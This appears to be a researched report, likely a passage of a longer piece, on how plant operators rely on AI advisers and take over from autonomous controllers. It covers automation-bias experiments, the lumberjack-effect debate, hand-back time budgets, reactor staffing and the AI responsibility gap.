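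According to the earlier estimate, the operator of a tank with 40 m³ of gas has about two minutes to start the backup supply before the pressure falls out of the safe band. Participants took about six minutes on average without the adviser and about two and a half with it. The simulated tank may have held a different amount of gas, and reducing the pump's power gives the operator more time, but the adviser could well determine whether a novice acts in time.

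The adviser's users performed better but knew less about what was happening. During each scenario, experimenters asked participants what they understood about the situation, what they planned to do and what they expected to happen, and the adviser's users scored significantly lower overall. Yet the two groups gave similar ratings of their own situation awareness after each scenario. A company that asks its operators whether an adviser keeps them informed could therefore be falsely reassured.

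Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people using the adviser relied on it too much, while those who worked through the full procedure took longer but understood the situation better. They recommend using the adviser only when there is too little time for the procedure. This seems sensible, although the adviser's users may have scored lower partly because they spent less time on the fault.

The evidence on workload is mixed. In questionnaires, people who used the adviser reported less frustration but about the same overall workload. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) analysed body measurements from 41 participants. Those who used the adviser had significantly smaller pupils during critical alarms, which suggests less mental effort. Their pulse was also lower, but not significantly.

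Operators underused the AI adviser as well as over-relying on it. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many people in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the adviser only when time was short. Several did not notice its suggestion at first, which may help explain why reaction times to the first fault varied more among the adviser's users (a standard deviation of 131 seconds) than among the others (46 seconds). Some users skipped crucial steps. Others tried to follow both the adviser and the procedure, thought they conflicted, and stopped using the adviser.

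Participants did not always follow human advice either. During the third fault, a supervisor told them to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none of them did.

The experimenters never deliberately gave wrong advice. The closest they came was during the third fault, when the adviser first recommended a manual adjustment that could not work because the equipment had failed. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how good advice helps novices, but they cannot be used to estimate *d*.

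### What people do with wrong advice

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

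In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time without the AI, but only 6% and 3% of the time when they could consult it. Across the experiments, among people who were not paid for accuracy, correct answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right alone. In the one experiment that measured confidence, this group's average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100 with the AI.

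Financial incentives helped a little. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and did neither when they declined to answer. When the researchers also reminded people of this before every question, those with access to the AI consulted it less and got 16% right instead of 11%. They declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, but people with the same incentives and no AI declined 41% of the time. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it would on a control-room panel, and the results were similar.

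In a plant, the drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying than the drop in accuracy. An operator who does not understand an upset can call the supervisor, go back to the written procedure or shut the plant down, but a plausible diagnosis on a screen could make the operator less likely to do any of these.

The effect would probably differ in size in control rooms. Participants answering the film questions had no second instrument to check and no particular reason to think that an AI would be bad at such questions. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people's willingness to decline drops as much when the AI is usually right.

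They also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied whether an AI was right. People who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that participants accepted 80% of the wrong answers. If operators accepted wrong advice at that rate, *d* could be at most 0.2, below the 0.38 needed in the earlier example.

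The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues is more encouraging. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right.

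In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the gap, but they did not test this. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the cadets also had three more years to get used to AI.

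The cadets were also much better at the task. During practice they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. The groups still differed in how often they followed wrong advice after adjusting for practice scores, but it still seems likely that people who can do a job themselves find it easier to resist bad advice about it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. These figures are probably too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to change the answer. About 524 trials should have had AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of nine conditions), and the analysis counted 516.

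Wrong automated advice can mislead professionals even in their own field. Stein summarises an experiment in which clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. On these figures, the benefit would disappear if the AI were biased in between 20% and 28% of cases. In other controlled experiments, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing automated advice.

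Attitudes and effort also matter. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 people to tell real faces from AI-generated ones, with guidance that was right only half the time. Among those who believed the guidance came from an AI, people with more positive attitudes to AI did worse. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring behaviour, but very enthusiastic operators may still deserve extra attention in training.

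The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when each correction took extra work. In a control room, rejecting a recommendation should therefore take no more clicks than accepting it.

### Explanations, warnings and deciding first

A good remedy must make operators more selective, because making them more suspicious in general can backfire. Suppose a remedy raises *d* from 0.3 to 0.5 but also raises *f* from 0.02 to 0.03. If the advice is right 95% of the time, joint accuracy rises only to 0.9465, still below the 0.95 that operators would achieve by following the advice blindly. To exceed 0.95 at the new value of *f*, *d* would have to be above 0.57.

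Explaining AI advice has had disappointing results. When clinicians in the 13-state experiment saw explanations with a biased AI's diagnoses, their accuracy was 9.1 points below their unaided level, which was not significantly better than the 11.3-point drop without explanations. Raees and Papangelis found no effect on appropriate reliance from explanations that gave similar examples or listed the most important inputs, but they found a benefit from one form that required people to reason towards the answer.

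Explanations may be more useful to operators when they point to something the operator can check. "The nitrogen supply has failed because the flow is low" adds little if the flow reading itself is wrong. "If the supply has failed, the separate gauge on the supply line should read zero" gives the operator a way to prove the adviser wrong. This idea would need to be tested separately, and the check works only if the gauge is independent of the adviser's data.

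**Stated uncertainty** has little support so far. Raees and Papangelis list only one experiment on it, which found no effect. The West Point experiment tested something similar by describing some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with the well-tested advisers and 4.6% with the others, while the public hardly distinguished between them.

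The cadets were attentive to the label, but it didn't indicate whether a particular recommendation was right, because the researchers had assigned right and wrong recommendations to both kinds of adviser. A plant that displayed a badly calibrated confidence score would have the same problem, and the score might mislead its most attentive operators.

**Judging before seeing the advice** looks more promising. It is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures that improved appropriate reliance, although only a few experiments support each.

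The remedy of answering before seeing the advice may already have influenced many of the results. In 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed, people could give their own answer first, because the researchers needed that answer to measure reliance. The West Point cadets also answered first. Operators who see a recommendation as soon as the alarm sounds might follow wrong advice more often than these experiments suggest.

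Requiring operators to diagnose a problem before they see the advice takes time, which the adviser is supposed to save. The requirement suits slow problems, such as working out why a column has been using more steam since Monday. If the nitrogen supply has failed and the operator has two minutes, the delay could do more damage than the occasional wrong recommendation. For fast upsets, the company could have crews practise making their own diagnosis in the simulator and let them see the advice immediately in the plant.

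Having operators decide before they see the advice also doesn't prevent omission errors, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. Without an alert, they may not know there is anything to decide. The nearest equivalent is to have them check key instruments at set times, whatever the panel shows. The experiments on wrong advice provide much less evidence about omission. Kahn and colleagues could not measure it because their participants never had to notice a problem without a recommendation.

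**Training on wrong advice** has the best support from professional practice. According to Stein, aviation training reduces automation bias more when trainees experience deliberate failures than when instructors only warn them about failures, though neither eliminates it. In one research programme, pilots said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, then did so in the simulator. An operator who passes a written test on the limits of an AI adviser might still follow its wrong advice.

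### What carries over to trained crews

Only two of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used people with expertise in the subject or in AI. Evidence from licensed plant operators is even scarcer. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* describes a 1991 experiment at the Halden project, in which nuclear plant operators used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole control room. Their diagnoses improved when they had help from a computer program that followed rules written by experts. This supports the finding that good advice helps and means that the benefit is not limited to students.

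No published experiment seems to have given licensed operators deliberately wrong advice from a modern AI and counted how often they followed it. For now, a company has to work out which results from studies of other groups of people are likely to apply to its crews.

Novices can sometimes stand in for operators in research. The NRC studied novices performing common control-room tasks in three large experiments, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator to validate the findings. But experience probably matters more for recognising that a plausible diagnosis is wrong than for those common tasks.

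Stein reports that experts are generally less vulnerable to automation bias than novices but still make both kinds of error. This is the result that applies most readily to plant operators. The exact rates do not carry over, because operators know their plant far better than most people know the details of old films, and they have alarms, procedures and colleagues to consult.

Working in teams may help operators less than one would expect. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation failed to flag. A company should not assume that a second person in the control room doubles the chance of catching an AI's mistake, especially if both look at the same panel.

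An adviser would probably speed up licensed operators too, but by less than it did the students at the formaldehyde plant, because a licensed operator who has practised a nitrogen failure many times would not need six minutes to start the backup. It is more doubtful that licensed operators would lose situation awareness as the students did. In the nuclear simulator experiment by Jamieson and Skraaning, licensed operators became more aware as their procedures became more automated. Experienced operators may be able to use the time they save to look around the plant, whereas students may not know where to look.

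A company considering an AI adviser should therefore test how its own crews perform with and without one. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) offers a useful design from emergency medicine. Its 35 physicians and other qualified clinicians each worked through 12 time-critical cases: three without AI, three with an AI summary of the information, and six with a summary and recommendations. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. A plant could run the same comparison with simulated upsets to find out whether its operators need recommendations or do just as well with a summary alone.

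It is difficult to run a test in which wrong advice is as rare as it would be in service. If *d* is about 0.3, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 80 wrong recommendations, or about 1,600 recommendations in total if the advice is right 95% of the time. Experimenters avoid needing so many by making the advice wrong much more often, but people in a plant would have had months of good advice before the first serious mistake. Stein warns that a 95% accurate aid may cause its worst failures after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. A short test with frequent errors is therefore likely to overestimate how many mistakes a crew would catch.

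One way around this is to spread the test over the simulator training that crews already do. If 20 operators each faced four planted errors over a year, mixed in with many sound recommendations, they would provide the 80 cases.

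## Supervising an autonomous controller and taking over from it

An operator with an AI adviser still moves the controls, and so keeps some feel for the plant even when the advice is good. With an autonomous controller, the operator only watches, perhaps for months, but has to take over when the controller fails or reaches a limit. Researchers have argued for more than 40 years about how well people can do this, and still disagree about the evidence.

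### What automation leaves for people

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants. It describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as possible. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them.

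The operator's remaining work is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over from it. Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced operators change a set point, they make few moves and the process settles smoothly at the new level. Novices overshoot, and the process swings around the target. The skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching may handle the plant like a novice. Such an operator cannot easily tell whether swings in pressure come from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also need more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

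Taking over also requires knowledge. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Most of those supervisors have probably retired by now.

Operators who have only been watching may also know too little about the present state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but operators who have to take over in an emergency don't have that time.

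Research on vigilance has found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Alarms therefore have to detect abnormal conditions, and somebody still has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators log the readings is a poor way to keep them attentive, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

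It is also odd to ask operators to check a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than they do. They cannot follow its calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. For example, if a controller fails once every ten years and five crews share the shifts, each crew can expect to face a failure once in 50 years. But Bainbridge did not measure how quickly skills fade or how much worse people perform after a year of watching the controller.

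### The dispute over the degree of automation

If Bainbridge is right, a plant that automates more of its work should run better on ordinary days and worse when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The 2014 review of 18 experiments found this pattern using a rank correlation, which is +1 if every step up in automation raises the measure and −1 if every step lowers it.

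| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off was sharpest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. That figure is uncertain because only six experiments included the change, and at most four of them measured performance after a failure. It is still a reason for concern if a plant is about to let an AI control its valves.

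Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Eight crews used four versions of a computerised procedure system, one manual and three with increasing automation, to test the valves that relieve excess pressure. During the test, one relief valve stuck open. A later disturbance brought the relief system into use, and then the reactor tripped. Each time, the crew had to close a second valve to stop the reactor losing coolant. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, note that nuclear plants are making more use of such systems.

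More automation did not significantly worsen the crews' handling of the stuck valve or change their workload, and their situation awareness rose. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of slides on the same experiment, gives an effect size of 0.30, meaning the degree of automation explained about 30% of the variation in awareness scores after setting aside other known differences. The effect is large, although the overall test only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.05).

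But as automation increased, the operators themselves reported more difficulty carrying out the procedures (effect size 0.20) and rated their cooperation with the automation lower (0.41).

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested the theory properly. Three of the four had worked on the 2014 review. Their main objection was that the automation had not failed. The plant's relief valve stuck while the procedure system kept working, and it is not surprising if a working aid helps people deal with a broken valve. In a proper test, the aid would disappear or suggest a wrong step.

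Wickens and colleagues also doubted the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the experimenters compared their ratings with experts' ratings. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues added that eight crews might be too few to reveal an effect, that the experiment had no measure of routine performance for comparison, and that the operators' complaints deserved more weight.

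Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To make up for the shortage of crews, they added data from two more scenarios, which gave the analysis a 94% chance of detecting the kind of effect they were looking for. They still found no effect of automation on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). This addresses the complaint about too few crews well, but not the complaint that the automation never failed.

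They took up that complaint in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues that researchers have defined failure too narrowly or too broadly, and uses three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. Automation can do exactly what its designers intended and still cause trouble, for example when a sensor gives it a false reading. If the nitrogen controller overfills a tank because its pressure sensor has drifted, it has not broken down in the narrow sense, but its operator would certainly say it had failed.

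Critics in the exchange that followed accepted that a stuck valve was a relevant test, but objected that the crews met a similar fault in every scenario, so it could surprise them only once. They also objected that the awareness questions came at the end, when the crews might already have worked out what was wrong. From a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, they linked 58% to crews who had lost awareness of what was happening. These cases show that experts can lose awareness too, but a list of accidents cannot show how often the same automation prevented one.

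The experimenters replied that they had randomised the order of the conditions and that crews still varied in whether and when they closed the second valve, so the repeated fault had not become easy. They also said the operators were handling several problems at once, which made the work more demanding than following a checklist.

Another experiment, run in 2009 and described by Jamieson and Skraaning, came closer to autonomous control. Automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers looked for signs that operators had lost track of events and flagged 17 of 144 observations as probable cases. After experts examined these, the expected drop in performance did not appear. But this is only weak evidence that the problem does not exist, because the experiment was exploratory and also changed the displays, staffing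 and difficulty.

The lumberjack effect is therefore fairly well supported for simple laboratory tasks and unproven for trained crews. Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that a company should not assume that automating more of a procedure will make its operators less aware. Their results do not establish that operators can take over smoothly from a controller that goes wrong after running a distillation column for a year, so a company that wants to rely on such a takeover would have to test it.

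### Letting operators see what the controller is doing

Displaying the controller's activity can help people supervise it. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes this as making the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects directly observable. Engineers call this transparency, but the word also has the opposite meaning. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish automation that people can see into from automation they see through, like a clean window, without noticing it.

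Boeing's MCAS software, which could push down the nose of a 737 MAX airliner, was hidden from pilots. Skraaning and colleagues cite emails between the developers and the regulator as evidence that this was deliberate. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after false sensor readings triggered the software. Hiding automation can free operators to think about other things, but only if the automation fails safely without their help.

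Evidence is mixed on whether people perform better when they can see what automation is doing and why. The best-known design method displays the automation's goals, reasoning and predictions, and the US military has sponsored most of the work on it. In the experiments that Skraaning and colleagues reviewed, task performance improved in some cases but not others, and effects on workload were mostly weak. One experiment found small gains in situation awareness and another found none. The displays also showed different information under the same headings, so a failure might be due to the principle or just to a poorly designed display.

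Even a good display helps only if operators look at it. *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman, 2015) concludes from a review of research that the more reliable the automation, the less likely an operator is to recognise its failure. Operators with a lot of other work are also less likely to monitor reliable automation. The display therefore has to make checking quick. It also has to show which mode the controller is in. In a nuclear plant, for example, the turbine can follow the reactor's power or the reactor can follow the turbine's demand, and an operator who takes over believing the wrong mode is active may make things worse.

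For the methanol tank, the most useful item might be a countdown to the upper pressure limit, based on a separate pressure sensor. An operator could directly compare the minutes left with the time needed to intervene.

### A time budget for hand-back

Hand-back works only if the operator can finish before the plant reaches its limit:

time available > time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act

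The plant also needs time to respond, and the clock starts when the fault begins, which may be well before the alarm.

The hardest fault in the formaldehyde experiments was in the reactor's cooling. Participants without the AI adviser took just over three minutes on average to switch the cooling to manual, even though they were sitting at the controls and expecting faults. An operator who had watched an autonomous controller work perfectly since midnight would probably take longer to react, though a licensed operator might diagnose the fault sooner.

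Suppose an autonomous controller runs the reactor's cooling, and the reactor would reach its temperature limit 18 minutes after a fault if nobody intervened. In the experiment, 18 minutes was the length of the task, so using it as the time to reach the limit is an assumption. All the times in the table are also assumptions.

| Stage | Minutes if the controller hides the fault | Minutes if the controller reports it early |
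|---|---|---|
| Fault begins until alarm | 7 | 2 |
| Notice the alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnose the fault | 5 | 5 |
| Decide what to do | 1 | 1 |
| Act | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature stops rising | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 12 |
| Left over from 18 | 1 | 6 |

The controller can hide the fault by compensating for it. As the cooling weakens, the controller opens the valve further, so the temperature hardly changes until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge called this camouflage and recommended that automatic systems also watch for unusual movements in what they control. Here, an alarm on the valve position would give the operator five more minutes to respond.

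A time budget based on averages is not enough, because half the crews may be slower than average. Suppose the operator's four steps take eight minutes on average, and the times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two minutes. With a margin of one minute over the average, about 31% of crews would be too late. With a margin of six minutes, about 0.1% would. The second figure is too low to use in a safety calculation because it leaves out crews who never find the right diagnosis. HSE's usual figure of one failure in ten is a more realistic guide.

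The company can also work backwards from the limit to find when the alarm must sound. If no more than one crew in ten may be too slow, it must allow 8 + 1.28 × 2, or about 10.6 minutes, for the operator and another two for the plant. The alarm must sound at least 12.6 minutes before the limit, so in this example it must sound within about five and a half minutes of the fault.

If operators need more time to take over than a fault allows, the company has to change the plant or the controller. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. When a process has to keep running, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have practised until they can do it without thinking, and equipment can carry out any steps they have no time for. Faults that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the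 consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge thought the company should not build the plant.

An operator who takes over within the time available may still know less about the process than they would like. Even an early alarm leaves only 16 minutes before the limit, which barely matches the shortest time that Bainbridge's manual operators spent getting a feel for the process. The hand-back procedure should therefore begin with an action that is safe whatever the cause, such as holding a steady flow or cutting the feed, and leave the full diagnosis until the plant is stable.

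### Keeping skills that operators rarely use

The butadiene column at Yokkaichi shows how much practice automation can remove. Operators used to adjust its valves about every 15 minutes, or 35,000 times a year. If five crews shared the work equally, each made about 7,000 adjustments a year. After the AI controller took over, the crews had no routine reason to adjust the valves.

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. At Yokkaichi, one hour in a 12-hour shift would give each crew back about 580 manual adjustments a year. It would also lose a twelfth of the benefit of automation, so a 40% saving in steam would fall to about 37%. That seems a small loss for keeping operators able to run the column, provided that manual control is safe enough to practise on the live plant.

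Alternatively, the division of work between operators and automation can change with conditions, so that operators do more when they have time. Oxstrand and colleagues found many studies suggesting that this could allow more automation with fewer of its drawbacks, although the results depend on how it is designed. The changes have to be predictable, because being unsure who controls a valve is worse for an operator than being out of practice.

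An hour of routine control maintains an operator's feel for the process but gives little practice with faults, which operators can get on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves. Operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions and to learn to recognise faults from how readings change over time. Bainbridge considers it a mistake to deliberately make the real controller fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

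No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted training for extreme situations to focus on general strategies, such as how to solve a problem with the information available, rather than on specific responses. It makes little sense to train people only to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover the situation. An instructor could give a crew a fault that no procedure covers, with one instrument reading wrongly, and assess how they test their ideas.

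Operators may resist losing their skills before managers notice the loss. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual. This could have been disobedience, but the operators may also have wanted to stay able to take over, because being responsible for a machine is a worse job without that ability. A company that forbids such switching should at least find out why operators do it.

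Bainbridge's proposals are sensible but don't specify how much practice crews need. A company can work this out by testing crews in a simulator before the AI controller starts, then again after three, six and 12 months. If hand-back times grow beyond the time allowed, the crews need more practice or the controller should have less authority.

### One crew for several reactors

Automation looks most attractive financially when it lets a company employ fewer operators, and some small modular reactor designs depend on smaller crews. *Addressing Work Design in Future Operations of Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (Reegård, Drøivoldsmo and Kwei-Narh, 2024) examines a concept in which three operators run up to 12 reactors. The standard US minimum for a site with one reactor, when it is running, is two senior operators and two other operators (section 50.54(m)).

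Reegård and colleagues compared the documents for this concept with those for a conventional plant, with the help of two nuclear process experts. They expected operators to have better information and tools but greater mental demands, less variety in their work and less support from colleagues. Operators might have too little to do at some times and too much at others, and their roles might conflict. The team planned to test these predictions in simulators.

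Operators risk being overloaded mainly by common-cause faults, which affect several reactors at once. Suppose each operator supervises four reactors, and each reactor needs eight minutes of attention once a day at a random time. When one reactor needs attention, the chance that the operator is already busy with another is about 3 × 8/1,440, or one in 60. But if the electricity grid fails and all four controllers hand back control at the same time, an operator who deals with them one at a time would not reach the last for 24 minutes, which is too late for a plant with the 18-minute limit in the earlier example.

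Designing each reactor to shut down and cool itself for hours without anyone's help would do more than adding a fourth operator, because the 24 minutes would no longer matter. A company that wants a small crew should therefore work out the time budget for the worst shared fault, including a software error that affects every copy of the controller at once.

The NRC followed similar reasoning when it proposed Part 53, a separate set of rules for new reactors, in October 2024. The proposal replaced the fixed table of crew sizes with a staffing plan that each company would have to justify by analysis. It also divided plants by whether safety depended on human action. At plants that needed people to deal with accidents, the NRC would license each operator and senior operator individually, as it does at existing reactors.

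Plants that could keep the public safe without human action could instead use "generally licensed reactor operators". A general licence in the rule itself would authorise these operators once they completed the company's approved training, so they would not apply to the NRC individually. The distinction is reasonable if it is true that nobody needs to act. If that claim depends on an AI controller recognising every accident, the company has only moved the uncertainty from the operator's licence to the software.

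NRC's *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026), a short presentation from February, lists issues that the agency expects advanced reactors to raise, including the choice between individual and general licences, alternatives to the standard crew sizes, training run by reactor vendors, and remote and autonomous operation.

Remote operation changes the time to act, the last term of the time budget, more than it changes the other terms. Sending a command over a network takes very little time, as the remote adjustments to the PUR-1 research reactor showed, and a delay of a second hardly matters when the operator has 18 minutes. But the link may fail together with the controller, or the fault may require someone to turn a valve by hand. If the nearest qualified person is 40 minutes away, the time to act is at least 40 minutes, and the reactor has to stay safe by itself for longer than that.

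## Who is responsible when the AI was involved

An operator who is 40 minutes away cannot close a valve in 18 minutes, and it would be unfair to blame them for failing. AI can put an operator at the controls in a similar position, because they may have no way to tell that the AI is wrong, or may find out too late to do anything about it. The company still has its legal duty, but that does not settle whether anyone deserves blame, and some philosophers argue that for some accidents nobody does.

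### The responsibility gap

The argument goes back to 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, set it out for machines that learn. It has three premises:

1. It is fair to blame a person for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. A learning machine reduces both the operator's knowledge and the operator's control.
3. Nobody else gains what the operator loses.

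If all three are true, there will be some harms for which it is fair to blame nobody.

Matthias first describes how operators and manufacturers divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement does not fit a machine that changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so an error does not necessarily mean it was badly made.

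A plant that freezes its model before using it avoids this version of the problem. But nobody can fully predict how a frozen neural network will respond to untested inputs, so the argument still applies in a weaker form.

Matthias was writing about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that there are at least four kinds of responsibility and that AI can leave a gap in each. The table applies their categories to a plant.

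| Gap | What is missing | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A controller bursts a tank in a way that nobody could have predicted |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | An operator can tell the next shift only that the AI recommended the new flow |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A regulator relies on a private firm's AI to review a safety report and cannot explain the result |
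| Active responsibility | People who know about their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to meet it | Engineers look only at how much steam the AI saves |

The last gap is probably the most dangerous in a plant because it opens before anything goes wrong. It is also the easiest to close, since managers can give someone the job and the time to do it.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is plausible, but the argument needs a very demanding version of it. People do not normally have to foresee the exact harm to deserve blame. A drunk driver is to blame for hitting someone, even without knowing in advance who it would be. Similarly, a manager who connects a model to a nitrogen valve without a clamp can predict that it may well set a wrong flow, even if not which one. Matthias half concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible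 for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats that as a separate point. After a plant accident, it would be at least as important to find out why somebody let the AI control the valve as why the AI moved it.

The second premise is true of only some installations. An AI adviser leaves the operator in control of the valve but may reduce what they know, as it did for the students at the simulated formaldehyde plant. An autonomous controller can reduce both the operator's control and their knowledge. But an adviser that gives an accurate warning ten minutes early increases the operator's control by giving them more time to act.

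People seem to notice when automation takes control away from them. They usually judge the delay between a deliberate action and its effect to be shorter than it is, and psychologists use this illusion to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens. In 2012 Berberian and colleagues, at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, found that the illusion weakened as automation took over more of an aircraft supervision task. Participants also reported feeling less in control.

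Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested responsibility more directly with 274 people who supervised a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, and each time the supervisor had seven seconds to choose from six actions. For some participants, an AI greyed out options it rated unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash.

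Participants with a single option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they had contributed less to it and knew less about the situation. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly from one another. But accuracy improved only for the group with one option, so the AI was most useful to the people who felt least responsible.

That feeling seems fair, because these participants could only accept the AI's choice or reject every action. Operators with a career and a licence at stake might feel differently from people recruited online. Still, a company that gives operators one "accept" button should not assume that pressing it makes them feel responsible for the result.

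The third premise is the weakest. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that military commanders can be responsible for what autonomous weapons do, because being in command is a form of control. Plant managers are in a similar position, since they choose the AI, set its limits, decide how many operators to employ and see the test results. Suppose simulator tests show that crews need two and a half minutes to start the backup nitrogen supply, but the tank allows only two. Managers who install the controller anyway know that a failure of the main supply will probably take the tank outside its safe range, and they could prevent this by keeping more gas in the tank. They therefore bear the responsibility that the operator has lost. They may deserve more blame than an operator would have, because they had months to consider the decision.

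### Many hands

Knowledge and control can also be spread across so many people that nobody has enough of either. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that it was familiar from bureaucracies and companies long before AI.

A vendor might know that its model performs badly when the nitrogen supply pressure is low, while the maintenance team knows that the supply regulator sometimes sticks and the shift supervisor knows that the AI often runs unattended at night. Each fact seems tolerable by itself, and only someone who knew all three would expect an accident. AI makes such cases more common by adding a vendor, a data team and perhaps a cloud provider to the people already involved in running the plant.

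Even here, somebody should have had the job of bringing those facts together. If the site's safety manager had that job and did not do it, the manager may deserve blame. If nobody had it, the fault lies with whoever organised the work. The gap then covers only accidents in which everyone did their job reasonably well and nobody could have been expected to see the danger. Matthias accepts that such accidents happened before AI. If a technician on Earth steers a remote vehicle into a hole during a Martian sandstorm, nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost.

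The philosopher Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that the responsibility gap exists. He argued that Matthias relies on too narrow an idea of responsibility, and that people hold each other responsible in several ways, which can adapt to new technology. Another philosopher, Peter Königs, argued in 2022 that people who believe in the gap have not made clear when it occurs or why it would be a problem.

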